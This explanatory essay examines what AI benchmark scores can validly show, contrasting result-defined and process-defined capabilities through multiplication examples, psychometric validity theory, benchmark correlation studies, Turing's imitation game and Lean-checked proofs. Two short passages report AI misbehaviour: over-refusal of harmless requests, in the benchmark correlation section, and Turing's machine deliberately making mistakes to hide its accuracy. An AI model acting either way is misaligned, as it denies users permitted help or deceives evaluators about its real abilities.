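# Defining AI capabilities by results or by process: what a benchmark score can validly show

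## Two claims that one test score can support

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Each question or task is called an item. People usually care about the items only because they stand for something wider. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

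Psychologists use the word "construct" for the attribute that people take a test score to measure, such as spatial ability or reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an AI capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Validating a score means gathering evidence that it supports a particular interpretation. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, not the test, and the same score can support one claim well and another badly.

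Two kinds of claims about capabilities are easily confused. Some concern an outcome-defined construct, which a test-taker has if it reliably achieves a stated kind of result by any means. Others concern a process-defined construct, which a test-taker has only if it reaches the result through a stated kind of operation. Much of the argument about what AI systems can "really" do depends on which kind of construct a word like "reasoning" refers to.

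### Two models that score 95%

Suppose a benchmark tests multiplication of two three-digit numbers. There are 900 three-digit numbers, which make 810,000 ordered pairs, and the designer draws 1,000 of these pairs at random. Two hypothetical language models each score 95%.

The procedural model does long multiplication. It computes the nine single-digit products, lines them up by place value and adds them, occasionally making an error. The recall model has stored about 676,000 of the 810,000 products, scattered at random. When a product is missing, it averages the two neighbouring products. For 347 × 728, it averages 346 × 728 = 251,888 and 348 × 728 = 253,344 to get 252,616, which is correct because the product increases by the same amount each time one factor increases by one. If a neighbour is also missing, it guesses wrong. If the model has stored a share *p* of the products, its expected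 score is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*², so *p* = 0.835 gives 95%.

The claim "gets these products right" is true of both models. The test is good evidence for it, because with 1,000 random items the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. The claim "multiplies by a general procedure" is true only of the procedural model, and adding more three-digit items would not reveal this difference in the total score. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* likewise distinguishes generalizing to more items of the same kind from generalizing to the construct.

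The 95% score does not carry over to six-digit products for either model. There are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers. The recall model has stored none of them and has no neighbours to average, so it should score close to zero. The procedural model needs 36 single-digit products instead of nine. If its slips are independent and happen only in those steps, its chance of a clean run is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%. Calculating that figure requires both the score and a description of the process.

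The line between recall and procedure is not sharp, because a procedure can rely on recall. Suppose the recall model also stored the products of numbers of up to three digits and had a rule for combining them. It would split each six-digit number into two halves, look up the four products, shift them and add. If each look-up were right 95% of the time, this model too would get about 81% of six-digit multiplications right. Most people would say that it had a general procedure. A schoolchild's long multiplication also relies on memorized products, only smaller ones. The original recall model lacked a rule for combining what it had stored, so a claim about process has to state which operations count.

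Real networks show the same divergence. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained six small networks on a single step of binary multiplication, using numbers of two to six binary digits. All six learned the step perfectly. When Wei ran the step repeatedly to produce whole products, five of the networks fell to 0% on longer numbers. The sixth, with 321 adjustable parameters, was right on every sampled pair up to 4,096 binary digits, or 2,467 decimal ones. (The equal scores here concern one step of the calculation and not finished products, so the parallel is close but not exact.)

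A model's written working does not show which of the two claims is true either. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained very small models to write out each step, and some reached 100% on addition and subtraction of numbers up to three digits. Performance fell to zero on four-digit numbers, which the training had not included.

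A real model may resemble neither invented one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced basic arithmetic in several language models to individual neurons. They found many crude rules rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. For example, one kind of neuron becomes active when an operand falls within a certain range. Together, these rules account for most of the correct answers.

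The strongest current models can multiply numbers much longer than three digits. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tests models on seven products, with five attempts at each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. The hardest item was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model could store the products of all nine-digit pairs, so success at that length is evidence against plain recall. But the digits in this pair are so regular that their product quite possibly appears in training text. The result doesn't show which procedure the models use.

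### Right result, intended process, human-like process

Even the right result is something the test's designer has to define. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it lies within 0.5% of the true value. For 347 × 728, that rule accepts anything from about 251,353 to 253,879, which includes the answers to 346 × 728 and 348 × 728. A model that always gave the answer to a neighbouring problem would often pass.

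The response process is the series of operations that leads from seeing an item to giving the answer. The intended process is the one the designer meant the items to require, and a human-like process is one that resembles what people do on the same items. The intended process and the human-like process can differ, although critics and defenders of AI systems often treat them as the same. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies by a valid procedure that works for any numbers that fit in its registers, but no person multiplies that way. The calculator uses the intended process if the designer meant "any valid general procedure", but not if the designer meant "the method taught in school".

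People multiply in several ways. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares three methods that a model might follow: working in columns, splitting a number into parts and multiplying each, and rounding and then correcting the result. The test results favoured splitting for both text and image inputs. All three methods are valid, and a benchmark designer who wants evidence of multiplication presumably has no reason to prefer one.

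A process can also look human in outline but alien in detail, so whether it counts as human-like depends on how close a resemblance is required. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on four-digit products, one with 100% accuracy and the other with less than 1%. The successful network follows the outline of long multiplication. It computes products of digit pairs, stores them at earlier positions in the text and retrieves them to compute later digits of the answer. But it represents the digits themselves through periodic waves, which place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism.

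A claim about process also needs to specify whether it describes the network alone or the network with its tools. Many language models can pass a multiplication to an external program. As *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) points out, the program then returns the result without the network performing the algorithm. In that case, "gets the product right" is true of the model with its tool, but "multiplies by a general procedure" may be true only of the combination, not of the network itself.

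A model's mistakes can sometimes reveal differences in process that its total score hides. If the procedural model takes 7 × 8 to be 54, its answer is off by two, or by two followed by some zeros, while the recall model's wrong answers would scatter near the true value. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked for such patterns in small models in *Close enough?*. Two models from the Qwen family had fairly similar overall accuracy, at 56.4% and 60.8%. When the 56.4% model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the 60.8% model and about 44% by chance. The gap suggests that the two models work differently inside, but it does not establish how, and Bolton and colleagues leave direct examination of the networks to later work.

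### What each claim needs by way of evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the contrast from which most later work on validity starts. In some cases an investigator accepts a set of operations, an outside criterion or a defined universe of items as an adequate definition of the attribute. An employer who uses a block-sorting test to predict output on the job needs to know only how well the two correlate, not what sorting blocks involves. Multiplying three-digit numbers correctly is this kind of attribute. The 810,000 pairs of such numbers are the whole universe of items, so a random sample of them is enough to test it.

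Other attributes are not "operationally defined". Nobody accepts any one criterion or list of items as fully adequate to define them, so the investigator has to argue for the interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test needs no further defence as a predictor of sweating. But a claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, the test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

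This contrast only partly matches the one between results and processes. A three-digit test operationally defines neither "multiplies by a general procedure" nor "handles whatever arithmetic an office needs", even though the second concerns results alone. Constructs defined by process always need the kind of argument that Cronbach and Meehl describe, and constructs defined by results need it whenever those results go beyond any list of items that the tester can sample.

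The argument relies on what they call a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve observations. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but they speak of temperature in both cases because one theory ties both measurements to the same quantity.

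Such a network would include the predictions that the procedural model's accuracy falls gradually as the number of steps grows, that it does better on items without carrying, and that the familiarity of the numbers makes no difference. For the recall model, familiarity should matter a great deal. Studies of real models give some support to both sets of predictions. Bolton and colleagues found higher accuracy on products that need no carrying, while *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* cites a correlation between arithmetic performance and how often the operands occur in the training text.

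Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people work through a test. In one case, this showed that a Navy aptitude test drew on two different abilities. Susan Embretson later called evidence about processes "construct representation" and evidence from correlations "nomothetic span".

The profession's shared guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition names five sources of validity evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) phrases them as questions. For the multiplication test, they are roughly as follows.

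- Content: do the items sample the whole domain of the claim, or only its three-digit corner?
- Response processes: do test-takers carry out the operations that the interpretation presupposes?
- Internal structure: do the items relate to one another as the theory predicts, for instance with more errors where there is more carrying?
- Relations to other variables: do scores go together with scores on longer products or on division, and less closely with scores on, say, geography?
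- Consequences: what happens when people act on the scores, and do any bad effects trace back to a fault in the interpretation?

No claim automatically needs all five kinds of evidence. The three bodies give an example from mathematics, where several routes may lead to a correct solution. If the construct concerns only whether the test-taker solved the problem, evidence about the route is not needed. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane built theories of validity around the idea that the evidence needed depends on how the score is interpreted.

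A score can misrepresent a construct in two ways. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something outside the construct. If the multiplication items were long word problems, weak readers would lose marks because of their reading. For AI tests, Stanford AIMS Lab cites prompt layout and some models' preference for multiple-choice answers in a particular position as sources of this variance. Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it would not predict performance on larger numbers.

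The test items alone can't show whether either fault is present, because that depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the construct is getting three-digit products right, the recall model's stored products are a legitimate cause of success, but they are a source of construct-irrelevant variance if the construct is multiplying by a general procedure. Similarly, the restriction to three digits is harmless for the narrow claim about results but a serious gap for any claim about multiplication in general.

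## Construct representation and nomothetic span

Most of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, such as correlations with other measures, becomes available only after a test exists. Embretson, a psychologist who works on test design, notes in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* that such data help to explain an existing test but do not guide the design of a new one. For this reason, Embretson split construct validity into two parts in 1983. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve the items. Nomothetic span concerns how people's scores relate to other measures, such as other tests or school grades.

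The results of a test can form a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. A study of construct representation compares the columns to explain why most people solve one item and few solve another. The researcher proposes a process, works out which features of an item should make that process harder, and checks whether those features predict error rates and response times. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, also list eye-movement recordings and experiments that alter the items as suitable methods. A study of nomothetic span compares the rows by correlating each person's total score with something outside the table.

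Evidence for construct representation can be strong while evidence for nomothetic span is weak, and vice versa. Suppose a clerk shuffled the names in a table of test results. Every item would be as hard as before, so a model of item difficulty would fit just as well, but the correlation between total scores and school grades would fall to about zero. Now suppose a test developer replaced every item with one that people solve in a quite different way. If the new items ranked people in the same order, every rank correlation with other measures would stay the same.

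Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, long had a wide nomothetic span, though how people solved its problems was poorly understood. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing, which the test-taker picks from eight options. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) recount in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* that John Raven ranked his types of problem by intuition and clinical experience. Later editors chose and ordered the problems by how many people got them wrong, without any theory of how people solve them. Yet when researchers mapped the correlations among many tests taken by 241 high school students, Raven's test lay near the centre, close to other complex reasoning tests with quite different content. Similarly, Yang and Embretson argue that factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlations,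 has taught psychologists an enormous amount about how mental traits relate to one another but little about what the traits consist of.

Early mental testing comes close to the opposite case. *The Second Century of Ability Testing* (Embretson, 2003) describes how Francis Galton and James McKeen Cattell tried to measure intelligence through reaction times and sensory tasks. It is fairly easy to describe how people do these tasks, at least compared with how they solve a matrix problem. But in 1901 Clark Wissler found that the scores hardly correlated with one another or with school achievement. Grades in gym predicted school achievement better than the scores did. Identical pocket calculators are the extreme case. An engineer can describe exactly how they multiply, but they all get the same score, so their scores cannot correlate with anything.

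Embretson regarded construct representation and nomothetic span as related. Designers who know which processes a test's items require should be able to predict which other measures its scores will correlate with. For example, a matrix test that excluded abstract rules would draw mainly on working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), so it should correlate with fewer other tests.

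### What makes a matrix item hard

Carpenter and colleagues tried to explain the processes people use to solve Raven's test. They recorded what college students said as they worked, where they looked and which mistakes they made. One of their sample problems follows three rules. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square; each row contains dark, striped and clear lines; and the lines keep the same direction within a row. Some of the wrong options fit only one of these rules, so a wrong choice can show how far a student got.

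Carpenter and colleagues concluded that everyone works through a problem in small steps, comparing figures and finding one rule at a time. The main difference is that better solvers can find rules that are more abstract and keep track of more goals and partial results at once. The researchers built these differences into two computer programs. FAIRAVEN performs like the median student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN, which handles more abstract rules and more goals, performs like one of the best. The programs show that the proposed processes are enough to produce such scores, but the eye movements and spoken reports are better evidence of whether people use those processes.

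If the theory is right, researchers should be able to build items of a chosen difficulty. Embretson tried this in a 1998 study using thirty blueprints, each specifying a combination of features, such as the number of rules and whether they were abstract. Each blueprint yielded five items with different shapes, for 150 items in all. Embretson also added three visual features to the theory: whether figures overlay one another, fuse together or appear distorted.

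Embretson reports that the multiple correlation between these features and item difficulty is typically close to .80, so they account for about 64% of the variation in difficulty. The rule-related features mattered much more than the visual ones. This is evidence of construct representation, and it doesn't require knowing how the test-takers did on any other test.

### Adding difficulties or multiplying chances

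Studies of this kind need a formula that links item features to the chance of a correct answer. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, adds the features up:

ln[Pᵢⱼ / (1 − Pᵢⱼ)] = θᵢ − (qⱼ₁η₁ + qⱼ₂η₂ + … + qⱼₖηₖ) − c

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i solves item j. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when that probability is 50%. θᵢ is the person's ability. Each q is the amount of a feature in the item, such as three rules, and each η is how much one unit of that feature adds to the item's difficulty. There are k features, and the constant c fixes the zero point of the scale.

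Embretson gives weights for ninety of the generated items: 0.715 for each rule, 0.784 for abstraction and a constant of −2.142. The weights come from an extended model in which items also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak solvers, but the calculations here ignore those differences. A concrete item with three rules and no visual complications has a difficulty of 3 × 0.715 − 2.142, which is almost zero, so a person of ability zero has a 50% chance of solving it. A fourth rule lowers the chance to 33%. A person whose ability is one unit higher has a 57% chance on the four-rule item, so the extra unit of ability more than offsets the extra rule.

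The fit of such a model measures how well a theory explains differences in item difficulty. Embretson used an index on which a model that treats all items as equally difficult scores 0 and a model with separate parameters for every item scores 1. The linear logistic model scored about .71, and a model with separate parameters for each of the thirty blueprints scored .94. Items from the same blueprint are therefore similar in difficulty, as the theory predicts, but the listed features do not fully explain why some blueprints are harder than others.

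Embretson, who earlier published as Susan Whitely, developed a multicomponent model for items that require several distinct steps. In its basic form, the chances of completing the steps multiply:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ₁ × Pᵢⱼ₂ × … × Pᵢⱼₖ, where ln[Pᵢⱼₘ / (1 − Pᵢⱼₘ)] = θᵢₘ − βⱼₘ for each step m from 1 to k

Here k is the number of steps, or components. Pᵢⱼₘ is person i's chance of completing step m of item j, θᵢₘ is that person's ability at the step, and βⱼₘ is the difficulty of the step in that item. Suppose someone has a 0.8 chance of finding the rules in a matrix and, once they are found, a 0.5 chance of keeping them all in mind. The chance of solving the item is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Even a perfect memory would raise that chance only to 0.8, whereas in the additive model enough ability can offset the difficulty added by any feature.

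Another person might find the rules half the time and keep them in mind 80% of the time. Both people would solve 40% of such items, so their total scores would not show that they tend to fail at different steps. Items that varied the two steps separately could show this, and so might a separate test of memory.

Carpenter and colleagues' theory seems to imply that the chances of handling each feature should be multiplied, because a solver who misses or forgets one rule cannot work out the whole answer. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, checked this by re-analysing the answers of 633 people from schools and clubs for the gifted, who had solved matrix items for a study Preckel published in 2003. They compared the linear logistic model, which is additive, with a method that multiplies the chances for each feature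 but gives each person only one overall ability. For the eighteen items analysed, the additive model's difficulties correlated .91 with the actual ones, against .70 for the multiplying method.

That result is evidence against simple multiplication, but weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. The multiplying method was unstable. When Preuß and Preckel applied it to two descriptions of the same data, it ranked the features by difficulty in two almost unrelated orders. Multiple-choice answers also let people who have found only some of the rules eliminate some of the options. Participants had also studied explanations of all the rules beforehand, which probably left them less to discover. However, a simpler regression didn't support multiplication either, so instability alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

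Both models assume that people solve an item in broadly the same way, but Embretson describes evidence that they sometimes don't. Some matrix items can be solved by an easy rule, in which the figures in the first two columns add up to the third, or by a harder one that tracks where each shape occurs. A statistical analysis of 34 items found two groups of people who differed in which items they found hard. For one group, an estimated 39% of people, the items with the easy rule were much harder than for everyone else, as if this group did not know the rule. Their total scores were also lower on average. Embretson asks whether the two groups' abilities are comparable at all, since the lower-scoring group might do much better if someone told them the rule.

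### Two paper-folding tests

If span depends on construct representation, changing how people solve a test should change what its scores correlate with. *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer* (Embretson, 1996) tested this prediction with two tests of spatial ability. In both, people see a flat pattern and decide which solid object it would fold into.

The conventional test came from the Differential Aptitude battery. Many of its wrong options have surface markings that do not match the pattern, so people can rule them out by describing the markings in words, without mentally folding anything. Embretson's Spatial Learning Ability Test uses wrong options that this strategy cannot eliminate, and it varies how much rotating and folding each item needs. Earlier models of item difficulty and response times had indicated that Embretson's test involves less verbal processing than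 the conventional test. The 1996 study tested whether that difference also appears in the correlations.

A person who takes both tests may carry a strategy over from one to the other. Embretson therefore randomly assigned 209 undergraduates to two groups, one starting with the new test and the other with the conventional one. Everyone also took four tests of spatial ability and four of verbal reasoning. Embretson used one of the verbal tests, in which people translated symbols into language, to measure linguistic coding, the ability to put things into words. After Embretson removed extreme scores, 187 students remained, 97 in one group and 90 in the other.

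The results came from a factor model, which estimates how strongly each test depends on a few underlying abilities. These estimates, called loadings, can be read roughly as correlations.

| Test | Loading on linguistic coding | Loading on spatial visualization | Raw correlation with the coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test, designed to block verbal strategies | .33 | .74 | .44 |
| Conventional test | .52 | .68 | .41 |

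The loadings fit the prediction. The new test depends less on linguistic coding and slightly more on spatial visualization, the ability to manipulate complex shapes mentally. Embretson concluded that designing a test from a theory of processes can change its span.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the loadings. Embretson reports no significance test of the difference between them. If they were ordinary correlations in groups of 97 and 90, the gap between .52 and .33 would be about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. Loadings have somewhat different errors, so this is only a rough guide. More troublingly, the predicted contrast appears only in the factor model. The raw correlations with the coding test differ only slightly, and in the opposite direction.

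There is better support for a broader finding, that people probably solve some "spatial" items partly in words. The factor model fitted significantly worse when Embretson assumed that linguistic coding was not directly related to any of the spatial tests. The study is a good example of how to connect the two parts of construct validity, but it does not firmly establish that the new design changed the nomothetic span.

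### Correlations between AI benchmarks

For AI benchmarks, the rows of the table are models instead of people. When two benchmarks rank many models in a similar order, this gives evidence about span. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest such study by number of benchmarks, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families, such as Llama and Qwen, on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety.

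Desai and colleagues labeled each benchmark with the concept its developers meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They then adapted a scheme that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Under the adapted scheme, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models in similar orders (convergence) and agree less with benchmarks that have different labels (discrimination). A shared format, such as multiple choice, should not produce more agreement than a shared concept.

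They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. On the other four, answer formats had distorted the rankings. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions are to answer in a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. The reason is clear from reading the items, but not from the correlations alone.

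Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label ranked models in similar orders. But benchmarks with different capability labels often agreed just as well. Reasoning and knowledge, for example, could not be distinguished, and only summarization was distinct. Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often near or below zero.

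A benchmark with low agreement may still be good. Desai and colleagues compare such benchmarks to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. The scores did clearly separate some concepts. Scores for correct refusal and for avoiding over-refusal moved in opposite directions, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

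Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers on 37 of the benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave every AI model a single ability for both and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two predicted held-out answers, measured by the probability of ranking a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Separate abilities raised this probability by an average of only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. For refusal paired with over-refusal, the increase was 0.062.

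This analysis works item by item, but it is not a study of construct representation because its statistical model assigns each item a difficulty value without including features that might explain it. Fischer's and Embretson's models aim to provide that explanation.

Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by format into multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted greater agreement.

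The correlations also cast doubt on what some benchmarks measure. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, when they release a model. On average, this score's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were 0.15 stronger than its correlations with other bias benchmarks. The items suggest why. One describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Swapping the names would help separate these explanations, since a model that relies on the stereotype should still choose John, while one that guesses should not favour him.

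### Why related models tend to correlate

High correlations between capability benchmarks are weak evidence that models use the same process on each, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at many things. Suppose a model scores g + u on a multiplication benchmark and g + v on a history benchmark, where g is the general benefit of size and training, and u and v are subject-specific influences unrelated to g or to each other. If g has a variance of 4 across the models and u and v each have a variance of 1, the two scores correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 across all the models but do not correlate among models with the same g.

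This calculation doesn't depend on how the models multiply. In one population, every model might multiply by recall, with larger models storing more products and more historical dates. In another, every model might use a general procedure, with larger models making fewer errors and also storing more dates. The correlation between multiplication and history scores could be 0.8 in both populations.

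The models with published weights in Desai and colleagues' study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers acknowledge that their tests of discrimination do not account for a single dominant dimension of general ability, and they suggest that future work could remove it statistically before comparing benchmarks. Until someone does so, the failure of reasoning and knowledge to separate has at least two plausible explanations. The benchmarks may draw on the same process, or they may draw on different processes that improve together as developers build bigger models.

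Five models from one developer do not provide five independent pieces of evidence, because they often share training data and design. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated the uncertainty of their correlations. This guards against false precision, but it does not remove the common influence of scale. They also found that the patterns held separately for models released before and after October 2024, but that comparison does not hold scale constant either. A causal theory of validity requires the attribute itself to produce the scores, so even a perfectly precise correlation would not establish validity.

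Psychologists face a similar difficulty, because people's scores on almost all ability tests correlate positively. Embretson raised this as a reason why redesigning a test might barely change what its scores correlate with. Researchers in both fields usually respond by studying how the features of items within a test affect performance. Scales of item demand for AI apply a related idea across many benchmarks. Within a single test, a researcher could give language models matrix items built from Embretson's blueprints, vary the number of rules while keeping the level of abstraction fixed, and then do the reverse. If extra rules lowered a model's performance but greater abstraction did not, that would be evidence about the model's process that correlations between total scores could not provide. Even if a model found the same items difficult as people do, it might not use the same process, since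 an item with more rules requires more work from almost any solver.

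## The case for defining capabilities by results

Evidence about the process behind a result is slow to gather and often fits several explanations. One response is to define capabilities by results alone.

### Turing, McClelland and the levels of AGI

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour, because the original question seemed to him too meaningless to discuss. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before.

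Turing's imitation game uses typed messages, which hide looks and voice, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". Memorizing the sonnet would not help much with this question, although the philosopher Ned Block later objected that a large enough store of ready-made replies would.

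The game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, which is not always the result people want. In another of Turing's examples, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. The slip may well be deliberate, since Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose to hide its accuracy. Turing considered passing sufficient to show that a machine thinks, but not necessary, because a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it lost the game.

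The psychologist David McClelland took a similar position when he attacked the use of intelligence tests in hiring and college admissions. In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*, McClelland (1973) wrote that "the best testing is criterion sampling", where the criterion is the performance the tester ultimately cares about. He argued that testers should measure how well people drive with a driving test, not a paper test of following directions. To select police officers, they should follow some officers around, list what they do and sample from the list. He contrasted this with a three-hour test for would-be officers in Boston, which required them to know words such as "quell" and "pyromaniac".

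McClelland also argued that nobody can fake the criterion performance. Nobody can pretend to spell correctly in a spelling test, for example. Faking becomes easier as the link between test and criterion becomes less direct. If a selection test for pilots asks about childhood piano lessons because the answers happen to predict success in training, applicants who find this out can say that they played. But McClelland also saw a danger in staying too close to the criterion. One training project had listed more than 50 separate skills for an apprentice woodworker, yet it had no simple measure of whether a service station attendant was pleasant to customers.

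McClelland's claim that intelligence tests are poor predictors of success at work is more contentious, and *A reconsideration of testing for competence rather than for intelligence* (Barrett and Depinet, 1991) re-examined it. The case for criterion sampling doesn't depend on that claim. Even if intelligence tests predicted driving ability fairly well, a driving test would probably predict it better.

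*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) takes the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper reviews nine definitions and proposes six principles. The first is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", which means that an AGI need not think like a human or be conscious. The paper's levels compare a system's results with those of skilled adults. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone, and the paper considers AlphaFold superhuman at the single task of predicting the shapes of proteins.

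*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework that divides cognition into ten faculties, also defines capabilities by results. Its wording suggests that processes are hard to leave out entirely. It defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions and making inferences "by applying logical principles", which, read literally, is a requirement about how a conclusion is reached as well as the conclusion itself.

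### Why leave processes out?

The simplest reason to define capabilities by results is that people use results. Morris and colleagues consider what a machine can do "more important for evaluating impacts" than whether it can think. A shop that needs the products of three-digit numbers has no reason to care whether they come from long multiplication or from memory. It would care if it started to trade in six-digit quantities, but a defender of the view can add that requirement to the definition. A model that only recalls three-digit products would then fail, because the stated result would be "multiplies numbers of up to six digits". Any difference in process that matters to a user should eventually change some result, but someone has to think of testing that result beforehand.

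Another argument is that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, and an interrogator could not tell the original from the copy. He also concluded that electricity is not essential to computing, since Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer, was entirely mechanical. Morris and colleagues similarly point out that the success of modern language models does not rely on human-like learning. This argument is strong against requiring a human-like process, but weaker against a definition that accepts any valid general procedure, since that definition already allows many mechanisms.

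Processes are also hard to observe. Turing wanted to admit to his test machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because the builders had used a largely experimental method. This description fits today's neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming step by step. Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic to individual neurons, but this kind of work requires access to a model's internals, and Burnell and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose how new systems work. The difficulty of measuring processes is a reason to avoid process-based definitions for now, but it does not show that such definitions are mistaken. Morris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks may make process-oriented metrics possible and relevant to future definitions of AGI.

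The last argument is that critics can change a process criterion each time a machine meets it. Turing noticed that showing how a machine could do something supposedly beyond machines rarely impressed anyone. People felt that the method, because it had to be mechanical, was "really rather base". If understanding a method is enough to disqualify it, no machine that people understand can meet the criterion.

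But critics can move result-based criteria too, by declaring that the last test was too easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that *Levels of AGI* only partly prevents this, because there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Process criteria can also be fixed in advance. For example, Embretson's theory of matrix items predicted which items would be hard, and the data could have contradicted it. So the argument mainly supports writing criteria down before the test, whether they concern results or process.

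### Proofs that a computer has checked

The case for defining capabilities by results is most convincing in mathematics. People or AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is valid regardless of how it was found.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture dates from 1991 and implies, roughly, that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the models produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. Even if the models tried thousands of dead ends or pieced the argument together from old papers, each step of the proof would be just as valid.

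How someone found a proof can matter for reasons other than correctness, such as credit. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American reports. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

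noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture in the title. If that judgment is wrong, the proven theorem is true but is not the conjecture.

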